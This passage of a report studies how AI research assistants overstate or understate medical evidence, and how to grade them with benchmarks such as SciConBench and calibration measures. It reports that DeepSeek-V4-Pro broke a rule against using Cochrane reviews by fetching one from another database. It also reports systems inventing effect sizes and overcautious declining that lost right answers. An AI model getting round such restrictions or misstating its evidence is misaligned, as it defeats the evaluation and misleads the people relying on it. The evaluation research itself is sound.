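The calculation requires a probability, and in Liu's experiment with investment returns, assistants stated probabilities that were too high. But a rough figure is often enough. In this example, perfect information is worth at least 8 whenever the treatment is between 8% and 84% likely to work. An assistant that isn't sure whether to say 30% or 60% can still report that a study might be worthwhile.

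### When a settled result may not be settled

Pooling the results after every study increases the chance of a false positive, because each analysis is another opportunity for a fluke. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, they will get a significant result at some point about 14% of the time. With ten batches, the figure is 19%.

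A simple but rather strict correction is to divide the 5% by the number of looks so far. The table applies this correction to the three historical cases. The *p*-values for the second and third were calculated from their confidence intervals.

| Case | Looks | *p*-value | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aprotinin and transfusion, 1992 | 12 | below 0.000001 | 0.004 |
| Streptokinase and death, 1973 | 8 | about 0.008 | 0.006 |
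| Front sleeping and sudden death, 1970 | 2 | about 0.024 | 0.025 |

The aprotinin result passes easily. The streptokinase result narrowly fails, so in 1973 it was reasonable to want one more large trial, but not 25 more. The sleeping result only just passes, and no statistical correction can fix the flaws in how researchers measured sleeping position. Sequential analysis is a less wasteful set of methods that apply a strict threshold to early results and relax it as data accumulate.

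Publication bias can also make a pooled result look settled when it isn't. Early trials tend to overestimate effects, as Clarke and colleagues note, partly because disappointing results are published late or never. An assistant can calculate how much missing evidence it would take to overturn a result. After the third kidney stone trial, unpublished trials showing no effect in about 870 people would have made the interval include zero. After the sixth, it would have taken about 10,400 people. A few small trials could easily go unpublished, but it would be hard to hide trials with three times as many people as all the published ones. The last two trials therefore had some value, even though they didn't change the conclusion.

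Some questions need a repeat study even when the pooled confidence interval looks narrow. The trials may all come from one team, or from specialist centres that get better results than ordinary clinics. In eleven trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed teenagers, the estimated benefit shrank steadily as trials accumulated. The researchers who pooled them thought better methods and a move towards ordinary settings might explain the decline. Surgery also changes as surgeons gain skill and get new equipment. According to *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time*, significant pooled results can disappear once large, well-designed trials are published.

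A worry about hidden trials is a good reason to search trial registers, which costs far less than running a new trial, and a worry about specialist centres is a good reason to run a trial in ordinary clinics. Neither justifies repeating the same small trial in the same kind of hospital.

### A rule for calls for research

Cochrane already requires something similar of its reviewers. Its standards, which Jones quotes, require that recommendations for research "should offer constructive guidance on addressing the remaining uncertainties". For an AI research assistant, the rule can be more exact. A call for research must name:

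1. the open question, including the people, the comparison and the outcome;
2. the study that would answer it, including its design and approximate size;
3. the result that would change the decision, and what the decision would then be.

If the assistant can't fill in all three, it should leave out the call for more research. It should also look for a cheaper source of the answer than a new study, such as a trial in progress or unpublished data. In 5 of the 100 uncertain reviews about pregnancy and newborn babies, the reviewers mentioned trials in progress that were likely to settle the question.

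In the kidney stone case, the rule gives a different result for each of the three open or closed questions.

| Question | What the assistant should write |
|---|---|
| Does the tablet reduce new stones in adults? | "The health service does not need another trial to decide whether to offer the tablet to adults." |
| Does it reduce operations in adults? | "Undetermined. A trial would need about 45,000 people to detect a fall from 40 to 35 operations per 1,000 four times out of five. The reduction in stones already justifies the tablet, so the result would not change the decision." |
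| Does it reduce new stones in children? | "No trial has enrolled children. A three-year trial against a dummy pill in about 1,700 children who have had a stone would detect an effect as large as the one in adults four times out of five, if their risk is similar. If the whole confidence interval showed a reduction, the service could offer the tablet to children. Otherwise it should keep to adults." |

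The second answer depends on the tablet being cheap and safe enough for the reduction in stones to justify it. If the health service would pay only for a tablet that also prevented operations, the decision would depend on whether this one does, and the assistant would have to compare the cost of a 45,000-person trial with the value of finding out.

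## Grading an automated report for how well it commits

A commissioner who has set a standard of proof still has to check whether the assistant follows it. Overall accuracy won't show this, because an assistant that overclaims and one that underclaims can get the same score. Overclaims and underclaims are easiest to count when the grader already knows the correct verdict on each claim.

### A test that constant hedging cannot pass

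A fair test contains supported, contradicted and undetermined claims in roughly equal numbers. If 80% of the claims are undetermined, an assistant that answers "undetermined" every time scores 80%. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, report that in one of their earlier experiments a language model judged fewer claims correctly than it would have by giving the same answer every time.

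Known answers can come from simulated data with planted effects, from experts who apply a written standard to each claim, or from a set of studies with the decisive one removed. The invented results below are for an assistant that judged 60 claims, 20 of each kind.

| Right verdict | Assistant said "supported" | "Contradicted" | "Undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 12 | 6 |
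| Undetermined | 5 | 1 | 14 |

The assistant got 41 claims right. It underclaimed on 10 (4 + 6) of the 40 claims where it could have, a rate of 25%, and overclaimed on 6 (5 + 1) of the 20 where it could have, a rate of 30%. The raw counts make it look too cautious because it had twice as many chances to underclaim. The remaining three errors are reversals, in which it called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported. A reversal is also an overclaim, but it usually does more harm, so it should be counted separately.

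Always answering "undetermined" would get 20 claims right and produce 40 underclaims. Always answering "supported" would also get 20 right, with 20 overclaims and 20 reversals.

### Weighting the errors by cost

With the errors in separate columns, the commissioner can multiply each count by a weight for how serious that error is, then add the results. The table shows these totals for the brain-data test by Zhong and colleagues, in which neither model made any reversals. Each sum lists overclaims first, and lower totals are better.

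| Cost of the errors | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Both cost the same | 18 + 11 = 29 | 7 + 22 = 29 |
| Overclaiming costs three times as much | 3 × 18 + 11 = 65 | 3 × 7 + 22 = 43 |
| Underclaiming costs three times as much | 18 + 3 × 11 = 51 | 7 + 3 × 22 = 73 |

Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 more overclaims than GPT-6 Astra and 11 fewer underclaims, so the better model is the one that makes fewer of the more harmful error. That would be GPT-6 Astra for questions about irreversible operations, where overclaiming is worse, and Claude Opus 5.5 for questions about cheap, safe treatments, where underclaiming is worse.

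Commissioners who run their own test need a fairly large one to compare assistants reliably. If one assistant's true overclaiming rate is 17% of its judgments and another's is 6%, as in these results, the test would need about 150 independent claims per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the Brier score measures

Some assistants give a probability as well as a verdict. The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, has three parts:

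Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of all the claims that are true. To find the other two parts, the grader groups claims with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and *b*. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

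Suppose half the claims are true, so *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.25. An assistant that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it has no resolution and scores 0.25. Another gives either 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten, so it is also perfectly calibrated. The share of true claims in each of its groups is 0.4 away from the overall share of 0.5, so its resolution is 0.4², or 0.16, which lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.09.

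| The assistant says | Right side of 50% | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | – | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 9 in 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 60% or 40% | 9 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 99% or 1% | 9 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The last three assistants have equally good information. The one that says 60% or 40% underclaims, but the commissioner could correct its forecasts by reading every "60%" as 90% and every "40%" as 10%. The commissioner can't correct the forecasts of the assistant that always says 50%, because it gives true and false claims the same number.

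A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of claims that are true. If nine in ten claims are true, an assistant that gives every claim 90% confidence scores 0.09, even though it can't tell true claims from false ones. Calculating the score also requires knowing whether each claim is true, so it works only in cases such as simulated data or questions that a later large study settled.

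### Accuracy against the share answered

An assistant that may decline to answer can raise its accuracy by answering only easy questions. A grader therefore needs two numbers, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those questions, which in the simplest case is the share it gets wrong. An assistant can lower its risk by requiring more confidence before it answers, but this also lowers its coverage.

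The table shows two invented assistants that each get 70 of 100 claims right when they have to answer everything.

| Claims answered, most confident first | Assistant A right | Assistant B right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| 80 | 62 (78%) | 57 (71%) |
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 36 (72%) |
| 20 | 19 (95%) | 15 (75%) |

If Assistant A answers only half the claims, it gives up 25 right answers to avoid 25 wrong ones. Assistant B gives up 34 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. B's confidence hardly distinguishes the answers it should keep from the ones it should drop, even though its silence looks like caution.

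Pavlíček and colleagues found something similar in real models. They gave four open models the same 300 fact-checking claims, each with a packet of evidence. The smallest model judged 186 correctly, but one from the same family with three times as many parameters got 156 right. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Declining the least certain cases cut the error rate substantially while still leaving a moderate share answered, whereas the choice of model made only a modest difference to accuracy. Their system splits a claim into conditions, such as the population and the outcome, and checks each one against the evidence. But its confidence score comes from the single essential condition with the clearest evidence for or against it, so a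 claim can score high even if the evidence for another essential condition barely passes.

They also set no penalty for declining to answer, on the grounds that a wrong conclusion does more harm than none. Under their penalties alone, no system could beat one that never answered. They avoid this by minimising risk at a required level of coverage, and a commissioner should likewise compare assistants at equal coverage.

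Graders should count "undetermined" separately from "I decline to answer." An assistant that correctly reports that the trials are too small to settle a question has answered it and should get full marks.

### Changing the evidence and checking the verdict

An assistant can reach the right verdict by luck or from memory. A paired test gives the assistant two versions of the evidence and checks whether its verdict changes when it should. The table applies this test to the kidney stone trials, using a standard that requires moderate certainty.

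| Change to the evidence | Claim | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first two trials (138 fewer to 18 more stones per 1,000) | The tablet reduces new stones | Supported | Undetermined |
| Report the same numbers from studies without random assignment | The tablet reduces new stones | Supported | Undetermined |
| Ten times as many people with the same rates (9 to 1 fewer operations per 1,000) | The tablet reduces operations | Undetermined | Supported |
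| Ten times as many people, with 297 and 300 stones per 1,000 (13 fewer to 7 more) | The tablet prevents at least 20 stones per 1,000 | Supported | Contradicted |
| Remove all the trials | The tablet reduces new stones | Supported | Undetermined, with no studies found |
| Put the trials in a different order | The tablet reduces new stones | Supported | Supported |

The assistant earns a point only if both verdicts in a pair are right. Giving the same answer every time earns nothing on pairs where the verdict should change, and guessing randomly among three verdicts earns a point on one pair in nine on average. The last row tests for the opposite fault, where the assistant changes its verdict whenever anything changes.

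Each version should go to a fresh session so the assistant doesn't see its earlier answer. Running the unchanged version several times shows how much the verdict varies anyway. Pavlíček and colleagues did this by asking one model five times with the passages in a different order, and they treat that variation as noise and judge every other difference against it.

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the removal test on all 300 claims. When they left only passages written for other claims, the systems still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. They don't count all of these verdicts as errors, because a model can remember a well-known claim and some of the verdicts may have been true. But if a research assistant gives the same verdict after its evidence is removed, a grader can tell that the verdict didn't come from that evidence.

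Removal tests alone favour cautious assistants, since "undetermined" is always the right answer once the evidence is removed. The third row of the table tests for underclaiming. The trials there include 34,000 people, so an assistant that still calls the claim about operations undetermined is hedging out of habit.

### SciConBench: grading written conclusions in health

SciConBench, the test by Jung and colleagues, is much closer to what commissioners ask for, because the system has to search the web and write a paragraph. The main experiment used the 268 of its more than 9,000 questions that came from Cochrane reviews published after every tested model's training data ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

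#### How it scores a conclusion

A language model splits the system's conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. "The tablet reduces new stones in adults, but its effect on operations is uncertain" contains two. Other steps make each fact understandable on its own and drop the irrelevant and repeated ones. A second model then compares the facts with the Cochrane review:

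- Precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts.
- Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' own conclusions that the system's conclusion covers.
- F1 combines the two and is low if either is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a conclusion has 20 facts, of which the review supports 10, contradicts 2 and doesn't mention 8. Its precision is 10/20 × (1 − 2/20), or 0.45. If the conclusion covers 4 of the reviewers' 10 facts, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.42.

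#### Keeping the answers out of reach

A system with web access can find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, a filter removes Cochrane's sites, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings, web pages that contain either, and search results published after the review. In a check of 150 tool outputs, the filter caught every copy of the review and about 97% of the outputs that gave away the answer.

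The instructions also barred systems from using Cochrane reviews, but some looked for them anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled one review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from a different database. The researchers then blocked that route.

| System | F1, reviews within reach | F1, reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 |
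| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Blocking access to the reviews lowered every system's score. Without any search tools, GPT-5.1 had scored 0.332 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.291. Compared with those scores, searching the web with the reviews blocked made GPT-5.1 slightly worse and barely helped Claude.

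#### Newer models

In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models with the reviews blocked, using 185 reviews published since July 2025. The table includes six of these models.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.402 | 0.329 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.295 |
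| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.481 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.372 | 0.300 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored clearly highest, well above the earlier best of 0.337, although the two rounds used different reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the most of the reviewers' conclusions but had the lowest precision. Its score excludes the 5 of 185 questions it declined.

The judge compares each fact with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so a true statement that appears only in the full review, or in no review at all, lowers precision. These scores therefore don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. In the main experiment, the reviews contradicted only 4% to 8% of the systems' facts, but between 45% and 84% of conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact, partly because the longest had more than 50 facts each. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers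 submitted them as answers, so a high score is possible, but only for text that closely follows the review.

Systems with full access to the reviews made serious errors too. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, scored 0.522, and Google's AI Overview scored 0.384. At least half of each system's conclusions contained a contradicted fact.

#### What went wrong

Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions to find out why they scored badly, and then examined the step-by-step logs of 20 runs. In 18 of the 20 logs, the system failed while drawing its conclusion. For example, it turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, or gave an effect size that appeared in none of its sources. Some systems overstated the certainty even after retrieving the Cochrane review. In 6 logs, the system searched for or chose the wrong sources.

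The conclusions both overstated and understated the certainty of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, to be better than usual diets at preventing heart disease, but the review rated the evidence as low to very low certainty. Other conclusions described high- or moderate-certainty evidence as weak.

One published example, which the researchers use to show a system getting the direction of an effect wrong, is more debatable. O3-deep-research had written that large trials found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot "may increase" the chance of a good recovery. Both could be true, because the review's statement covers clot removal in general and the system's covers only early open surgery. If the system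 did err, it underclaimed by reporting a nonsignificant result where the pooled evidence favoured surgery.

#### What the score misses about strength

An F1 score can't show whether a system's claims are too strong or too weak, because both kinds may count as "not supported". Under the recall instructions, the judge also accepts a conclusion that is broader than the reviewers' fact, so "the tablet reduces stones in everyone" could earn credit for covering "the tablet reduces stones in adults".

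The test also encourages calls for more research. Each system must explain what additional research would help, and the step that removes irrelevant facts explicitly keeps statements that more research is needed. Since Cochrane reviewers call for more research in nearly every review, such a statement will usually match the reference and raise the score, whether or not another study would change anyone's decision.

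A commissioner could adapt the method by keeping only the facts that state a verdict and marking each one "too strong", "too weak" or "matches". This would give the two error counts that F1 combines.

### When the reference answer is too cautious

If a Cochrane review calls the answer to a question "uncertain" when its own data settle it, a test based on that review will mark a correct, definite answer as an overclaim and reward hedging. Jung and colleagues treat the reviews as a gold standard, partly because updates rarely change the conclusions. But a needlessly hedged conclusion can also stay unchanged through many updates, especially if reviewers reuse the wording.

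The simplest remedy is to ignore the reviewers' prose. Many reviews publish a confidence interval and a certainty rating for each main outcome, so the grader can apply the commissioner's rule to those to get a verdict. This keeps the reviewers' habitual hedging out of the reference answers, although the certainty rating may still be too harsh.

To check for that, the grader can show experts the evidence and both verdicts without revealing which came from Cochrane. Suppose an assistant disagrees with the reviews on 30 claims, with 20 apparent overclaims and 10 apparent underclaims. If the experts side with the assistant on 8 of the apparent overclaims and 2 of the apparent underclaims, the corrected counts are 12 overclaims and 8 underclaims. The experts should also look at some claims on which the assistant and the review agree, because both could be too cautious.

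Later trials provide a further check. The grader can take reviews that called a question uncertain before a large trial answered it, and apply the rule to the studies available at the time. If the rule often gives the right verdict, the reviewers were too cautious, but if it is often wrong, their caution was justified.

### What deep research benchmarks reward

Jung and colleagues compared SciConBench with 12 earlier benchmarks, including several that ask for long research reports, such as DeepResearch Bench and ReportBench. They conclude that existing benchmarks mostly grade intermediate products, such as the quality of citations, rather than the final scientific conclusion. An assistant can score well on such measures by finding relevant papers and citing them accurately, even if its conclusion is noncommittal.

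Rubrics for whole reports can have the same gap. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026) had two experts grade four assistants on evidence about AI and employment. They judged the final synthesis on coherence, coverage, integration across sources, reduction of redundancy and "the quality of broader conclusions". Only the last criterion concerns the conclusion itself, and a low mark on it wouldn't show whether the conclusion was too strong or too weak. A well-organised report that ends in "more research is needed" could score highly on the other four.

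Some benchmarks grade the strength of conclusions. *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, the test of investigations, measures overstatement and checks whether a model that leaves a case open names the missing evidence. Zhong and colleagues count both kinds of error, but their overall score largely hides them. Verdicts make up 45% of that score, and the other 55% is for reproducible numbers and correct data handling, on which every run got full marks. Both models therefore scored about 0.88 overall despite getting 27% of the verdicts wrong.

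A rubric can grade the strength of each claim with one extra item, scored from −2 (much weaker than the evidence allows) through 0 (matches the evidence) to +2 (much stronger). The grader should total the negative and positive scores separately. Otherwise, a report that states half its claims much too strongly and the rest much too weakly would average zero, the same as a report whose claims all match the evidence.

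### Whether a model can do the grading

The doctors who checked facts for SciConBench took about six minutes per fact, while GPT-5.4-mini, the main grading model, took about two seconds. The model agreed with individual doctors on 70% of the precision labels and 85% of the recall labels. The doctors agreed with each other on 69% and 83%, so by this measure the model was as good a grader as a second doctor.

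That result depends on careful set-up. On the precision task, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy against the doctors' final labels ranged from 59% to 83% across the instructions and settings that Jung and colleagues tried, and more reasoning usually lowered it. The 83% comes from the same 123 facts they used to pick the best settings, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

When the model judge erred, it tended to be by reading too literally. In one case, the review had found that antibiotics don't help with colds or a closely related nasal infection. Both doctors counted this as support for a statement about sinus infections, but the judge did not. A literal grader may mark down an assistant that draws a sound inference and favour one that stays close to its sources' wording.

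Graders also differ in strictness. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, regraded 20 tasks with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 gave the same mark as the original grader, Terra, 81.2% of the time and was almost never more than one level away, but it marked more generously, raising the average score from 0.414 to 0.471. The ranking of the nine systems barely changed, with only two closely matched pairs swapping places.

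Claude Opus 5's own answers had the largest increase, from 0.550 to 0.656. This could be favouritism, but the other high-scoring systems also gained more than most of the low-scoring ones. It is safer to use a grader from a different developer than the assistant's, and to compare only scores from the same grader.

A larger grader may not help. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which two model roles quote evidence for and against a claim, a program checks the quotations, and a model acting as auditor judges what each one shows without knowing which side offered it. The procedure's definite verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, and using a larger auditor or one from another developer did not improve that. Replacing the smallest judge's verdicts with the procedure's raised the number of claims judged correctly from 186 to 195, but taking the majority of five answers from the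 same judge gave 196 at a similar cost.

#### Judging which research is better

Model graders do much worse when the question is broad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and that separated the two proposals by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which other researchers would agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

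The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, give or take about 5 points, so this is weak evidence of skill, especially since 60% was the highest score among many models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Choosing between proposals requires predicting which research will be useful, and the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions. Checking a conclusion against an interval and a written standard is much easier. A model grader should therefore get narrow questions, such as "Does the whole interval lie below zero?" or "Which population did the trials enrol?", rather than "Is this a good report?" Judging whether a study's method is sound is harder than answering such narrow questions but easier than choosing between proposals.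 *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgement using 1,099 machine-learning proposals and the soundness scores that peer reviewers had given the papers behind them.

#### Testing the grader

Whoever commissions a grader can test it with conclusions that match their evidence, plus a strengthened and a weakened version of each. The grader should flag both altered versions and accept the original. If it flags most of the strengthened versions but few of the weakened ones, its reports will make every assistant look prone to overclaiming.

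The results also allow a correction. If the grader catches a share *d* of real overclaims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other claims, the true share of overclaims is roughly

(share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If *d* is 90%, *f* is 10%, and the grader flags 20% of claims, the true rate of overclaims is about 12.5%. The same calculation works for underclaims.

### Grading one report without an answer key

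Most people have a single report and no reference verdict to compare it with. They can still check whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion, using a standard they write down before reading the conclusion.

1. **List the claims.** Write down each question the report was supposed to answer and the verdict it gives. If you can't find a verdict, record that as a fault, even if the report is full of accurate facts.
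2. **Find the numbers.** For each claim, look for the size of the effect, its interval, the certainty of the evidence and the people studied. If the report leaves them out, get them from the studies it relies on most.
3. **Reach your own verdict first.** Apply your standard to the numbers before you reread the report's wording.
4. **Compare the two.** Mark each claim "too strong", "too weak" or "matches". Check direction, size, certainty, population and cause separately, since a report can be too bold about one and too timid about another.
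5. **Delete each hedge.** If the sentence still matches the evidence without "may" or "some studies suggest", the hedge was needless.
6. **Add the missing limits.** Put limits such as "in adults who have had a stone" and "within three years" into each bold sentence. If that makes it noticeably weaker, the original was too broad.
7. **Question every "undetermined".** The report should explain why the evidence falls short. If the assistant hasn't finished searching, send it back to search.
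8. **Question every call for research.** Disregard it unless it names a study that could change a decision.
9. **Open the decisive studies.** Check the numbers in the two or three that carry the most weight, then search for a relevant study that the report doesn't mention. One important omission can overturn a verdict that matches all the evidence cited.
10. **Change the evidence.** In a fresh session, give the assistant the same studies without the decisive one, then with a much larger invented trial added. The verdict should weaken in the first case and become firmer in the second if the new trial agrees with the rest.
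11. **Count both errors.** Multiply the number of overclaims and underclaims by what each would cost you. For a report with three claims, look at the individual errors too, because one serious mistake matters more than the total.

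## How training and developers' written rules shape hedging

Whether an AI research assistant tends to overclaim or underclaim depends partly on how developers trained its underlying model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. The model therefore learns to guess or to withhold answers depending on which scores better. Some developers also publish rules on how their models should express uncertainty, and train the models to follow them.

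### Scores that favour guessing or silence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The student should always guess, because even a 5% chance of a point is better than none.

Deducting points for wrong answers in training raises how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and no answer scores zero, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Suppose the model is then used for work in which a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good. It should now answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, but it has learned to withhold answers when it is between 50% and 90% sure. If its confidence is accurate and evenly spread over that range, 70% of those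 withheld answers would have been right.

Penalties can also treat different kinds of uncertainty the same. One model might split its probability between a wrong answer and "I don't know", while another splits it between two wrong answers. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score that distinguishes such cases using the probability a model gives to every option.

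Experiments show that training can make models better or worse at hedging. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training on right-or-wrong scores alone made models' stated confidence less accurate. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, training for restraint greatly reduced overstatement. But Zhong and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's caution with brain data came from its training rewards.

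Human raters may also influence hedging, but it is unclear in which direction. A rater who can't check an answer might prefer a confident tone or a careful one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback, which apparently included complaints about both. The notes also describe the updated model's answers as more accurate, but give no figures.

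Models may also end reports with "more research is needed" because so many scientific papers do. Cochrane reviewers, for example, ask for more research in nearly every review. But imitation can't fully explain how models hedge, because the models that Polzak and colleagues tested rarely chose "uncertain effect", a conclusion reviewers often reach. A model might copy a typical paper's closing sentence and still claim too much in the sentence before it. Testing the imitation conjecture would require training otherwise identical models with and without those closing sentences.

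### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes not expressing "more or less confidence than it actually has", even if that means disagreeing with official scientific bodies.

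The constitution also forbids "epistemic cowardice", defined as "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". Askell and colleagues treat this as a breach of honesty and consider excessive caution as real a risk as harmful or dishonest answers. A model that adds "more research is needed" out of habit is not being deliberately vague, so the rule against cowardice may not cover it, but the calibration rule does if the model is confident of the answer.

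Anthropic mostly prefers teaching judgement to imposing rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule may change its behaviour more broadly. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is helping. They present this as their current understanding and don't describe an experiment that tests it. If they are right, training a model to add caveats on a few risky topics could make it hedge on other topics too, such as kidney stones.

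OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detailed guidance. It asks a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

How often a model should hedge depends on the gaps between the outcomes' scores, not just their ranking. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. A model should then stay silent if it is less than 38% likely to be right, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer confidently above 88%. If a confident wrong answer scores −1 instead, the ranking is the same, but the model should answer confidently above 71%.

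In its examples, OpenAI counts needless hedging as a fault. It rates a correct, well-known answer as having "minor issues" if the model adds "If I remember correctly". Another example involves a question about why one company wants to buy another. Stating a motive as fact is a violation, and so is replying only that it's hard to say and all just speculation. The acceptable answer gives the reported reasons, suggests another possible one and notes that neither company has confirmed them. An assistant can treat conflicting trials the same way, by reporting what each one found and what remains unknown.

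Under the same guidance, models should not put numbers on their own uncertainty unless a user or developer asks. Anyone commissioning research who wants a probability for each verdict should therefore ask for one.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle unsupported premises and to add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the current wording may differ.

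#### Whether the models comply

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. They wrote 596 prompts covering 225 specific requirements, and GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7. They took the median of five grades and counted a 6 or 7 as compliant.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
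| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These overall rates don't measure whether a model hedged too much or too little. The test has fewer than three prompts per requirement, most of them simple everyday requests, and it leaves out the long, tool-based tasks that research assistants carry out. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

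The constitution contains no measurements, but Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intended, for example in its system cards. The brain-data test provides some outside evidence. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 expressed too much certainty more often than too little, while GPT-6 Astra did the reverse. By the experts' standard, neither model consistently did what its developer asks, but one small test can't show how often they fall short elsewhere.

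### When a hedge is only a performance

A model can learn cautious wording without learning to judge evidence. For example, OpenAI instructs its model not to make confident claims about whether it is conscious, and the sample answer includes the words "I'm quite uncertain". OpenAI calls this a practical default that it believes reflects the scientific consensus. The position may well be right, but a model trained to follow the rule would write those words whatever it might otherwise conclude, so they don't show that it assessed the evidence and found the question unresolved.

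Training can turn a hedge into an uninformative habit. If an assistant writes "the evidence is limited" after two small trials and also after six large ones, readers learn nothing about the trials from the phrase. Training for restraint can cause this problem. The restrained model in *Not Until the Evidence Says So* usually failed to name the specific missing evidence when it left a case open, which suggests that it had learned to hold back more reliably than it had learned the reasons for doing so.

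A stated percentage may also not reflect how confident a model is. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that when a model writes that it is 80% confident, a reader could trust either that number or the probability the model assigned to writing it, and the two may differ.

### What happens inside a model that declines to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes experiments in which a model's decision to withhold an answer depended on its internal confidence. The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. In the instructions, they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that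 "It's better to be safe than sorry".

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| With the option to decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o's confidence, measured earlier, predicted far better than a question's difficulty whether it would decline to answer. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, corrected for overconfidence, was about 77%. That threshold is right if a wrong answer does a little over three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

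For every 1,000 questions, GPT-4o's caution prevented about 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. The caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The researchers then changed the internal confidence of an open model, Gemma 3 27B, using a technique called activation steering:

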